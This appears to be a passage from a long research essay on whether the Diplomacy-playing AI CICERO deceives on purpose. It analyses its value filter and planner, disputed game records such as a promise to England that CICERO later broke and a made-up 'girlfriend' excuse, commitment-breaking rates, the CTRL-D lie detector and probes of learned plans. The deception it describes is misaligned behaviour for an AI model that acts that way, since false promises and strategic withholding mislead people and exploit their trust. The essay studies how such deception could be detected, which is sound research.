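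Predicted effects on another player therefore influence what CICERO says and what it withholds. If an observer reran the filter with Austria's reply fixed, all eight messages would get the same score and the admissions would survive. By the behavioural test in the second section, the filter removes the admissions because of how Austria would respond to them, which is intent to influence Austria by withholding information. Whether it is also intent to deceive depends on whether Austria ends up mistaken or merely uninformed, which the filter doesn't compute.

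The designers intended messages to work this way, and they write that the calculation assumes "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". In a test on 127 dialogue scenarios, when experts preferred one message of a pair, it was the one the filter had kept 62 per cent of the time. This suggests that the filter modestly improves negotiating, but the test doesn't measure how much the filter conceals.

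Some omissions can occur without the filter. In another published example, CICERO plays England and plans to land an army in Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. The dialogue model mentions both moves to Germany but asks Russia only whether it would mind an army in Norway. The model learned from people, who don't usually announce an attack to its victim, so an observer can't assume that every convenient omission came from a value calculation. With the filter's record, the observer could check whether a more candid message was among the candidates and how it scored.

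If the dialogue model happens to write a false promise, this record, unlike the deviators' logs, also contains the value filter's scores for the planned betrayal after that promise and after seven other messages. The filter compares those messages only with each other, not with silence, and it keeps CICERO's orders fixed, so CICERO never searches for the best pair of a promise and a betrayal. The team's claim that CICERO doesn't intentionally lie, posted by MetaAI_Official, rests largely on CICERO planning first and then writing messages that are supposed to match the plan.

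### What a full record would contain

An operator who stored everything CICERO computes during a turn would have:

- the 35 candidate sets of orders for each player, with their anchor probabilities;
- the predicted policy of each other player, and the reweighted combinations;
- the value of each of CICERO's own candidates, and the one it chose;
- the orders it considered proposing to the partner, with their value to CICERO;
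- every candidate message, the intent behind it, and the filter scores.

An observer can recalculate much of this. According to the project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, Meta published the planner's code and offers the trained networks on request. An observer can delete a message, replace a reply or change λ, and run the planner again. The planner draws random samples, so one rerun is not enough when two moves are close in value. The published games include only conversations with players who agreed to their release, so a rerun may produce a different anchor policy where a conversation is missing.

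Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders CICERO submitted in league games with those it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. The submitted orders included an average of 2.60 support moves per game that matched another player's actual move, while the earlier ones would have included 2.08. Talking changed what CICERO played, though human players averaged 3.51 such moves.

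CICERO does not compute some other quantities, so an operator cannot store them. It does not estimate whether an incoming message is a lie. It only predicts the sender's orders, which may differ from what the sender said because another move is worth more. An observer can infer that a promise is suspect from a low predicted probability that the sender will keep it, but that probability could also reflect an expected honest change of mind.

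CICERO also does not represent trust over the long term. It reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn, and its value network takes the board and recent orders as input, but none of the conversation. It therefore gives the same value to two attacks that lead to the same position after the same orders, even if one of them broke a promise. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, one of CICERO's developers, as saying that it "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". On the next turn, the imitation network receives the old promise and the orders that broke it, and may predict that the partner will be less cooperative, but CICERO does not account for that loss when it chooses to attack.

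## Do CICERO's records show that it lied on purpose?

Everyone agrees that CICERO told other players things that turned out to be false, but there is disagreement about whether it already planned to break its promises when it made them. Its developers say that it changed its plans afterwards. Park and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* that at least one promise was false from the start. CICERO's plan at the time of that promise would settle much of the argument, but neither side has cited it.

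### The promise to defend the North Sea

The promise comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France against human opponents. Park and colleagues published a selection of its messages to Germany and England, which run as follows:

1. CICERO asks Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they agree on an invasion.
2. CICERO tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.
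3. CICERO tells Germany to go ahead, because "England thinks I'm supporting him".

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They say that CICERO never intended to keep its promise and that it planned a fake alliance to trick England into leaving itself undefended. In their view, CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it allied with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

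This argument assumes that CICERO's plans followed the same order as its messages. But CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so its plan could have changed more than once. A single change can't explain all three messages, but CICERO could have planned to attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending the North Sea when England wrote, and switched back before writing to Germany again.

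CICERO's design makes such a change of plan more plausible than it would be in a person. According to the supplementary materials by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO always predicted which orders a person might be discussing at that point in the conversation and added them to the options it was about to compare. A conversation with England could therefore add an order to defend the North Sea, and one with Germany an order to attack it. Each conversation ran on its own machine, so CICERO could even have had both plans at once.

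The dialogue model could have written the remark about what England thinks without the planner, even though it sounds like a confession. The model's input includes CICERO's conversations with all six other players, including the promise to England, and it had learned from millions of human messages how people talk to an ally about a victim. The closest thing in the planner to a belief about what England thinks is its estimate of the orders England expects from France. A log of that estimate would show whether the planner also predicted that England expected support.

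Still, England was mistaken by the time of the last message, whatever CICERO had planned when it wrote to England. CICERO used the mistake to encourage Germany, and none of the published messages corrects it.

### What the plan behind the promise could settle

To keep its promise, CICERO would have had to order a neighbouring unit to support England's fleet without knowing whether an attack would come. If a French unit was within reach, the orders CICERO was planning when it made the promise either included this support or did not.

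CICERO's developers say that it did not lie on purpose. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that they had designed CICERO never to "intentionally backstab", because its messages match the actions it plans at the time, though its plans sometimes change later. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion who worked on CICERO, said in a public question session that it lied only by accident, and that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them" (the comment was posted by MetaAI_Official). The team could evidently compare CICERO's messages with its plans, and Goff reports that they matched, but he gave no figures and named no games.

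Goff's claim is stronger than the one in the main paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues call CICERO "largely honest" and acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. When they tested the contradiction filter, 7 of the roughly 760 messages that passed it, or 0.9 per cent, were contradictions. At that rate, the 5,277 messages that CICERO sent in the league would include about 50 contradictions, more than one a game. This estimate is rough because the test was small and used an early version of CICERO, but it makes an accidental false promise a realistic possibility.

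The North Sea promise therefore has at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | CICERO's plan when it wrote to England | What else the record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO changed its mind twice | Support England | Plans without the support, both before and after the promise |
| Two machines had different plans | Support England | A plan to attack on the other machine at the same moment |
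| The dialogue model contradicted the plan | No support | No sign that the promise's effect on England helped to select it |
| CICERO selected the promise to mislead England | No support | More candid messages that the value filter dropped because England would have reacted to them |

If CICERO's plan included the support, the promise was sincere and Park and colleagues are wrong about it. If it didn't, they are right that CICERO made a commitment it did not intend to keep, but this would not prove their other claim, that CICERO did so in order to leave England exposed. The plan would be the same whether the dialogue model had made an error or the value filter had favoured the promise for its effect. An observer would also need the candidate messages and their scores to tell which had happened.

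One insincere promise would contradict the developers' claim, reported in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, that they had made CICERO "totally honest", but not the paper's phrase "largely honest", which allows for exceptions.

Adam Lerer said the team abandoned deception partly because CICERO was bad at estimating how lying would hurt its results in the long term, as mentioned in the previous section. It isn't clear from his remark whether an earlier version lied or the team only considered letting it lie. Either way, the developers made CICERO more honest by controlling its messages, not by improving the planner's estimates of these effects.

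### Can honest parts make a deceptive agent?

The writer Gwern argued in an online comment that CICERO could be deceptive even if the logs showed that every message matched the plan behind it, because "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". An agent might pick, from two equally sincere proposals, the one that later happens to give it a chance to betray its partner. If that kept happening, the agent would exploit people who trusted it, even though no component ever produced a lie.

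This is possible because CICERO proposed the orders that were best for itself among those its partner might plausibly give. Suppose CICERO plays Italy and is at peace with Austria. It can suggest that an Austrian army march east against Turkey or stay at home. The value network puts CICERO's position at 0.19 if the army leaves and 0.17 if it stays, so CICERO suggests the march and keeps the peace that turn, as it said it would. On the next turn, Austria's border is open and an attack has the highest value, so CICERO attacks.

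Every message in this example was sincere, and a log of intents would contain peaceful orders for each one. But the extra 0.02 may have come from the open border. The value network learned to predict final scores from self-play, in which players attack weakly defended neighbours, so a position with an exposed neighbour can be worth more. The march might also be worth more for an innocent reason, such as weakening Turkey.

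An observer could find out by continuing the game many times from both positions, with Italian attacks on Austria ruled out. If the march no longer had an advantage, the value of CICERO's advice came from a betrayal that was not yet in any plan. This would show that the advice was dangerous to trust, but not that CICERO intended to betray Austria when it gave the advice.

Gwern also suggested that an agent rewarded for winning may learn more directly which statements tend to lead to successful betrayals. This fits CICERO less well, because its self-play contained no conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues thought simulating them would take too much computation, and trained the dialogue model separately on human games. The value network therefore had no data on which sentences led to better results. The value filter did compare sentences by their predicted effects, but only on the recipient's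 orders for the current turn.

### Judging CICERO by what it did

England couldn't see CICERO's plan, and it would have been just as exposed after a sincere promise as after a false one. Some critics conclude that an agent's outward conduct is what matters. If CICERO makes a promise, benefits from another player's reliance on it and then breaks it, they see little point in asking what it had planned in between. Park and colleagues lean this way when they write that debates about definitions offer little comfort if AI systems undermine trust.

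There is a good argument for this view against the claim that CICERO merely changes its mind. A person who honestly changes a plan usually tells those relying on the old one. CICERO's rules made it start a conversation when it planned to cooperate with another player, but no rule made it write when it withdrew its support. If the dialogue model produced a warning, the value filter might drop it, because a warned player would defend better. CICERO could therefore make a sincere promise, abandon it a minute later and leave the other player to find out from the orders.

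An observer needs only CICERO's messages and orders, not its intents, to judge it this way. Park and colleagues found several cases in these public records. In game 438141, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take the easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

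The dialogue model wrote that explanation, and an intent contains orders but no reasons, so the reply is poor evidence of why the planner chose the attack. The explanation could still be true. The planner assigned a probability to each likely set of Russian orders, and a log would show whether it gave an attack on Austria a high probability that turn.

Selected cases like these can't show how often CICERO broke its word, or whether doing so helped it. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But CICERO was playing France, which did well even when copies of CICERO played each other. In 180 such games, run by Wongkamjan and colleagues for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, France finished with 2.8 more supply centres than Russia, the median power. The most useful form of communication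 added only 0.2 centres compared with sending random old messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Messages may matter more against people, who are easier to persuade than CICERO is, but a big win for France is weak evidence that lying helps.

Developers also can't tell what to fix from conduct alone, because England would have the same complaint whatever the cause. If CICERO abandons sincere promises too easily, developers could make its past statements count for more when it chooses its orders. If the dialogue model contradicts the plan, they need a better contradiction filter. If the value filter removes the warnings, they could switch it off.

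### The girlfriend excuse

One of the best-known examples of CICERO's dishonesty has no connection to a plan. CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human and therefore more trustworthy.

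The statement was false, but CICERO's intents could not include a phone call or a reason to invent one, so comparing the message with the plan would reveal nothing. The statement came from the dialogue model. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this model tended to invent personal details because players in the training data often chat about their lives, and CICERO had no facts to base such remarks on. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to make these inventions less common.

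The value filter could have favoured the excuse if the player's predicted orders were better for CICERO after it than after the other candidate replies. This is speculation, and only the filter's scores could confirm it.

The league players also believed CICERO was human because Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell them that a program was playing. The researchers wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and feared that players would treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several people said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. The researchers told all the players after the study ended. So if the excuse made CICERO seem more human, it reinforced a false belief that the researchers had deliberately left in place.

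### How often did CICERO break its word?

Wongkamjan and colleagues provide rates, which individual cases can't. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of CICERO in the other seats, so people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. CICERO won 20 of the games. Unlike the league players, these people knew in advance that they would be playing against a program. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

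To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to turn English messages into structured descriptions of the moves they mention, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway instead, the method counts this as a broken commitment, whatever the reason.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Reported rate |
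|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as CICERO broke commitments to people. But CICERO also wrote about twice as many messages as a human player, so the number of broken commitments detected per player was similar, at 1.3 a game for each CICERO and 1.4 for each person.

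The detector was also unreliable. In a check on about 4,800 messages, about half of the cases it reported were wrong (precision 0.51), and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones (recall 0.71). The comparison between CICERO and people would still hold if these errors were equally common for both, but they may not be. The detector recognises only commitments to specific moves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues describe CICERO's messages as more transactional than people's, so it may miss more deception by people than by CICERO. In one example, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with CICERO's Turkey without meaning it, and the detector couldn't register the deception.

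Players, however, suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected each other. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages to them as lies, but only 7.1 per cent of the messages from other people. They were poor judges, though. Senders marked 45 of the messages between people as lies, while recipients suspected 162 and were right about five. Players also became good at identifying CICERO, so some of their suspicion may have been distrust of a machine.

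Counting broken commitments misses many lies. People marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, but the detector found only 63 broken commitments in those conversations. Even if all 63 were lies, it would have missed more than three quarters of the lies people marked. Some of the missed lies were probably about other players or the state of an alliance, and wouldn't conflict with the sender's orders.

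### The comparison nobody has published

People who marked their messages recorded what they believed while writing them. CICERO could not do that, but its intents provide similar evidence for promises about moves. Each promise could be sorted into one of four groups, based on whether it matched the plan at that moment and whether it matched the final orders.

| Plan when CICERO made the promise | Final orders keep the promise | Final orders break the promise |
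|---|---|---|
| Matches the promise | Sincere and kept | Changed its mind |
| Conflicts with the promise | Insincere but kept | Insincere and broken |

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared only the promises with the final orders, so their count of 53 cases doesn't separate changes of mind from insincere promises, and it also includes the detector's errors. Apart from those errors, the cases could all be changes of mind, as the developers would expect, or they could all be insincere promises. The count also leaves out insincere promises that CICERO kept.

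The researchers logged 2,632 of CICERO's intents, but they used them to measure persuasion. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan. By this measure, 10.9 per cent of CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1 per cent of people's attempts to persuade each other. The same intents could help to test CICERO's honesty, but CICERO sent 20,270 messages in these games, nearly eight for each logged intent, so most messages would not have a separate record of the plan behind them.

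One of the researchers, Jonathan May, doubts that the messages had much to do with the plans. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes him as saying that what CICERO writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If he is right, CICERO's promises are things that Diplomacy players tend to say, rather than reliable reports of its plans or calculated lies. This is hard to reconcile with the expert test in the previous section, in which 93 per cent of messages were consistent with the plan. However, that test used selected situations and took place outside the league.

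For the 40 league games, Goff's remark is the closest thing to a published result. The project's instructions, copied by Ecosyste.ms, describe the game files that Meta released but don't mention the intent behind each message, the rejected candidate messages or the filter scores. The final orders are public. Because CICERO always played its latest intent, they show its last plan of each turn, but not what it had planned when it wrote to England a few minutes earlier.

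An observer with the public code and the trained networks could try to recalculate that plan. They would load the position and conversations from game 438141 as they stood just before the promise, run the planner 100 times because it samples randomly, and count how many plans included support for England. The promise was probably sincere if 95 of the plans included the support and probably insincere if only 5 did, while a result near 50 would be inconclusive.

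Even a clear result would leave some doubt. Park and colleagues quote from CICERO's conversations with England and Germany, so these are at least partly available, but missing messages from the other four players could have affected its plan. CICERO might also have been using an older plan when it wrote to England than the one the observer reconstructs.

If the plan was hostile, the observer could test the remaining claim, that CICERO selected the promise for its effect on England. The observer would keep the hostile plan fixed and generate many messages to England with the value filter on, then with it off. If the false promise appeared equally often both ways, it would look like an error of the dialogue model. If it was more common with the filter on, because the filter removed messages that would have made England suspicious, then England's predicted response helped to select the lie.

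## Can a value function detect lies in recorded games?

Nobody can rerun a human player's planning as they could CICERO's, so an observer of a game between people has only the board, the messages and the orders. The observer can still use these to estimate who would gain if a proposal turned out to be a lie.

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a lie detector on this idea, called CTRL-D, short for "CounTerfactual RL against Deception" (RL is reinforcement learning). It applies CICERO's value function, which learned from self-play to predict final scores, to players' proposals to each other. It is meant to warn people about offers that are too good to be true. In one example, Italy told France that it would move an army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this, and lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany.

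### Bait, Switch and Edge

In a proposal, the sender asks the recipient to give certain orders and promises certain orders in return. CTRL-D extracts both sets of orders from the English message with a parser like the one the same researchers used in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* to find broken commitments. The value function then scores different combinations of orders.

Let i be the recipient and j the sender. The proposed orders are âᵢ for the recipient and âⱼ for the sender. The orders that the recipient would otherwise give are aᵢ, and the orders with which the sender might betray the recipient are aⱼ. The value to a player of a pair of orders is u. CTRL-D calculates three differences:

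- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), which is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), which is what a recipient who accepts loses if the sender breaks it.
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), which is what a treacherous sender gains because the recipient accepted.

Suppose England asks Germany to move its fleet from Denmark to Sweden, and promises to keep an English fleet out of Denmark. Germany had planned to stay in Denmark. The values below are invented.

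| Germany's fleet | England's fleet | Value to Germany | Value to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Sweden | Stays out of Denmark | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Stays in Denmark | Stays out of Denmark | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Goes to Sweden | Attacks Denmark | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Stays in Denmark | Attacks Denmark | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Bait is 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03, so the offer looks attractive to Germany. Switch is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09, so the offer would hurt Germany badly if England were lying. Edge is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07, so lying would help England.

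None of the three quantities compares England's betrayal with England keeping its promise. In the table, betrayal is better for England by 0.22 − 0.19 = 0.03. If the first row were worth 0.24 to England instead of 0.19, perhaps because a German fleet in Sweden would hold back Russia, England would do better by keeping its promise, but Bait, Switch and Edge would stay the same. Edge measures how much the betrayer would gain from the recipient's trust, which is only part of the incentive to betray.

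The observer also has to supply two of the four sets of orders. CTRL-D draws the recipient's alternative orders from CICERO's policy, and the sender's alternative is a move the sender might play instead of the promised one. In the paper's worked example, Austria asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian unit in Serbia against Turkey, while hoping to get into Trieste. CTRL-D gives this proposal a Bait of 0.054, a Switch of 0.102 and an Edge of 0.011. The calculation assumes that Italy would otherwise have attacked the Austrian city of Vienna. If Italy had never considered attacking its ally, the same message might produce quite different values.

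### Adding the words

CTRL-D uses a small three-layer neural network to estimate the probability that a message is deceptive, rather than a fixed rule such as "flag every proposal with a Switch above 0.1". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts the message into a long list of numbers. CTRL-D adds Bait, Switch and Edge to the end of the list and feeds it to the network.

The network learned from twelve Diplomacy games, published by Denis Peskov and colleagues in 2020, in which players had marked which of their own messages were lies. The training data for CTRL-D included 344 messages from these games, 59 of them lies, in which experts had identified the negotiations by hand. Wongkamjan and colleagues added 1,500 messages that only the parser had processed.

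Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages in the collection as lies, or about 5 per cent. A keyword search classed 286 of these as deceptive moves because they contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". The other lies included false excuses and pretended friendship, but 459 fitted none of the categories. A value function is of little use for judging a message such as "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry".

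### Nineteen lies out of eighty

The main test used 1,000 other messages from the same collection, 80 of them lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that were lies, was 0.950. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall, the share of lies that it flagged, was 0.238. A player relying on CTRL-D would have received no warning about roughly three in every four lies, although the published paper's conclusion calls this recall good.

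With only 20 flagged messages, the result is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is well above what the other methods achieved.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| CTRL-D on messages with explicit proposals only | 0.868 | 0.413 |
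| Language model, asked for a verdict | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model, comparing orders one by one | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network using text and relative power | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| The players' own suspicions | 0.252 | 0.203 |

The language model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It received the board, the message and the orders that CICERO's policy predicted for the sender, and classified the message as deceptive or not. It flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages, including 412 truthful ones. Its precision was 0.095, barely above the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random, since 8 per cent of them were lies. The same number of random flags would have caught about 36 lies, seven or eight fewer than the model caught.

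In one of the baseline's false alarms, France truthfully described a supporting move and asked Austria to help defend Spain. CICERO's policy predicted that a French army in Munich would hold. The language model misclassified this as an attack on Germany and flagged France's message as contradictory. A second version of the baseline compared each predicted order with the message separately, and flagged the message if at least half of the orders didn't fit. It was slightly more precise but caught only about 5 lies. A player usually has several reasonable moves, so a mismatch with the one CICERO predicts is weak evidence of lying.

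This comparison does not isolate the benefit of the value function. The project page for *Should I Trust You?* describes the Llama baselines as zero-shot, meaning the model saw no examples of the task, while CTRL-D trained on labelled lies from the same collection. Llama 3.1 is also a small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do. Newer evidence from the hidden-role game Avalon suggests that the task is hard for prompted models. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.506 and 0.548 for five prompts, on a sample in which half the messages were deceptive, so guessing would give 0.5.

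The earlier neural network is a fairer comparison because it also learned from labelled lies. Its precision was only 0.263, but it differs from CTRL-D in more than the value function. CTRL-D's scores come from the text and the three values together, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

### The lies it missed

The parser could not extract a proposal from 41 of the 61 missed lies, so there were no promised orders to compare with a betrayal. According to the preprint by Wongkamjan and colleagues, all 41 fell outside the category of deceptive moves.

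In the other 20, the parser had made mistakes. When the researchers corrected these by hand, recall rose to 0.300, with CTRL-D catching 24 lies instead of 19. CTRL-D still missed about 15 of the 20 even with the right orders, so a better parser would solve only a small part of the problem.

Restricting the test to messages that explicitly proposed moves raised CTRL-D's recall to 0.413 but lowered its precision to 0.868. CTRL-D catches a larger share of the kind of lie it was designed to detect, but still misses more than half of them.

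One reason may be that CTRL-D compares orders for a single turn, while some deceptions take years of game time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 project in which language models play the full game, the model playing France demanded in 1906 that Italy withdraw two armies or face war. Italy fully complied with their agreements, but France invaded in spring 1908. A Switch calculated in 1906 would measure the damage from an immediate French betrayal, but the invasion came two years later.

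### A test on games without lie labels

The researchers then applied CTRL-D to messages from Meta's collection of 13 million webDiplomacy messages. CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7 per cent of these to be deceptive. The language model flagged 41.3 per cent when asked for a verdict, too many for the reviewers to check. Its order-by-order version flagged 6.6 per cent, with a precision of 28.2 per cent.

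A lower rate of lying alone would not explain the fall in CTRL-D's precision from 0.950 to 0.727. If 5 per cent of messages were lies and CTRL-D performed as before, its precision would still be about 0.92. The first result may have been due to chance, or the classifier may have learned habits of the players in the twelve annotated games.

The two tests also measured different things. In the first, senders had marked their own lies. In the second, reviewers used the message history and final orders to check whether the sender had done what the proposal promised. This check finds broken commitments, which include honest changes of mind. The 0.727 figure is the share of flagged promises that the sender broke. It is useful to a player deciding whether to rely on a promise, but it is weaker evidence that CTRL-D can detect lies.

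### Germany keeps its word

CTRL-D's single false alarm in the first test was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany revealed that Austria had asked for help pressuring Warsaw, said it didn't intend to help, and recommended that Russia move into Galicia. It promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden against England. Wongkamjan and colleagues explain that Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but followed through on its proposal.

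CTRL-D had found a real incentive to deceive. An agent has such an incentive if deceiving would leave it better off, but it has deceptive intent only if it acts for that reason. Germany may still have wanted a reliable neighbour for the next five years, or may have disliked lying. CICERO's value function doesn't take the conversation as input, so its estimates can't include the value of Russia's trust.

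A value function can also miss a lie. A player who misjudges the board may lie for a gain that doesn't exist, and an accurate value function would then show no incentive. The values are a strong outside evaluator's estimate of what a betrayal would achieve, which may differ from the sender's.

Since 19 of the 20 senders had admitted to lying, CTRL-D's combination of wording and incentives was a very good sign of a lie among these players. But the classifier learned that association from people in the same set of games, and it may not hold for other players, so the result doesn't show that CTRL-D detects intent. The association could fail completely for the agents built by Kramár and colleagues. Their Baseline Negotiators and Conditional Deviators negotiate identically, but only the deviators break their contracts. In the same position, both would propose the same deal with the same Bait,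 Switch and Edge, so those three values could not be used to distinguish the honest agent from the deceptive one.

Low values from an outside evaluator can still help to rule out some suspicions, although they can't confirm the rest. Starace and colleagues point out that, under the definition of intent in the second section, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it cannot influence. If the recipient would give the same orders whatever the sender wrote, the sender did not intentionally cause those orders by writing.

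### Evaluating the sender with its own values

Suppose a program played England in the invented example, and an observer had that program's value function and plan. The observer would no longer need to guess how England might betray Germany, because aⱼ would be the move England was planning. If England planned to keep its promise, aⱼ and âⱼ would be identical and Switch would be zero. A positive Switch would mean that England's promise conflicted with its plan and that, by England's own estimate, breaking the promise would hurt Germany.

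Instead of assuming that the recipient accepts, as CTRL-D does, the observer could also use England's own prediction of Germany's reply. As with the promises in the third section, the record would show intent only if it included how England compared sending the message with not sending it. Even the sender's own values may not reveal a preference, as with the bluff in Kuhn's poker.

Researchers may already have most of the data for such a test. Meta's webDiplomacy collection includes messages from both CICERO and people, and whenever CICERO was the sender, CTRL-D used the sender's own value function. Wongkamjan and colleagues report a single precision figure for the whole sample, and their reviewers checked final orders instead of CICERO's intents. The intents the same team logged for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* could fill part of that gap. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears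 to have tried the test.

The closest recent work, *Evolving Deception* (2026), separates deliberate lies from errors by sorting the private reflections that language-model agents write before they bid in a game. In one condition, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of its turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. The method depends on the reflections accurately describing how the agent chose, and it can't be used on non-linguistic agents, which don't write any.

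Some agents would be easier to examine because their designers included an observer's beliefs in the objective. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* describes deceptive reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises a reward that combines task success with what an observer infers about its goals. Someone with access to that reward could hold the inferred goals fixed and check whether the agent's best action changed. Neither CICERO's value function nor the objective of a network trained only to win has such a term. If such a network represents its opponent's beliefs, the evidence is somewhere in its activations.

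## Can a plan be read when it was learned inside a neural network?

Training by reward shapes only what a network does, so a network can learn to plan without producing any record of its plans. If an agent such as DeepNash has learned to work out future moves and the opponent's replies, it does so somewhere in its activations, in a form nobody designed or labelled.

Researchers have used probes and interventions to find signs of learned plans in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a single-player puzzle. They could use the same methods to look for planned deception.

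### Finding the plans of a Sokoban agent

A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. One bad push can make the level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The agent is model-free, which means it has no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. Its network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move. The agent trained for 250 million moves.

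DRC agents behave as if they plan. They outperform MuZero, a program that searches with a learned model of the game, and solve more levels when they have extra time to compute. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

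The researchers looked for plans made of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both concern the future, so they could fill in the correct values only after watching the agent finish the level.

They then trained linear probes, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of activations. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations for one square. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, so it was far too simple to work out a route by itself. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

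Some future moves are easy to guess from the position, so Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the visible board instead of the activations. They scored all the probes with a measure that gives the five answers equal weight, because otherwise a probe that always answered "never" would have looked accurate. The activation probes did far better than the baseline. Adding neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline a lot but made little difference to the activation probes, which suggests that the memory for each square holds that square's part of the plan.

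When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. The routes change as the network computes, with several growing at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the decoded plan first followed a route that looked promising but was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, giving it 15 extra memory updates, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a poor route is replaced by a better one.

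### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to one square at the start of the long route, leaving the agent to work out the rest. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each kind. The control used vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

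| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors worked much better than the random ones, and in the published examples the decoded plan also switched to the long route. But the random vectors diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. In layer 3, they averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five random probes, so at least one of them must have diverted the agent in more than 60 per cent of the levels. Without this control, a researcher who tried a single vector could easily have mistaken a general disturbance for a changed plan.

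Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies with the most readable plans tended to solve more levels when given time to think, as one would expect if the agent used its plans to solve levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already reported a plan representation that affects the agent's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and showed that training encourages this. In a game with an opponent, walking in circles might look like hesitation or a feint, although its only use is to give the agent more time to compute.

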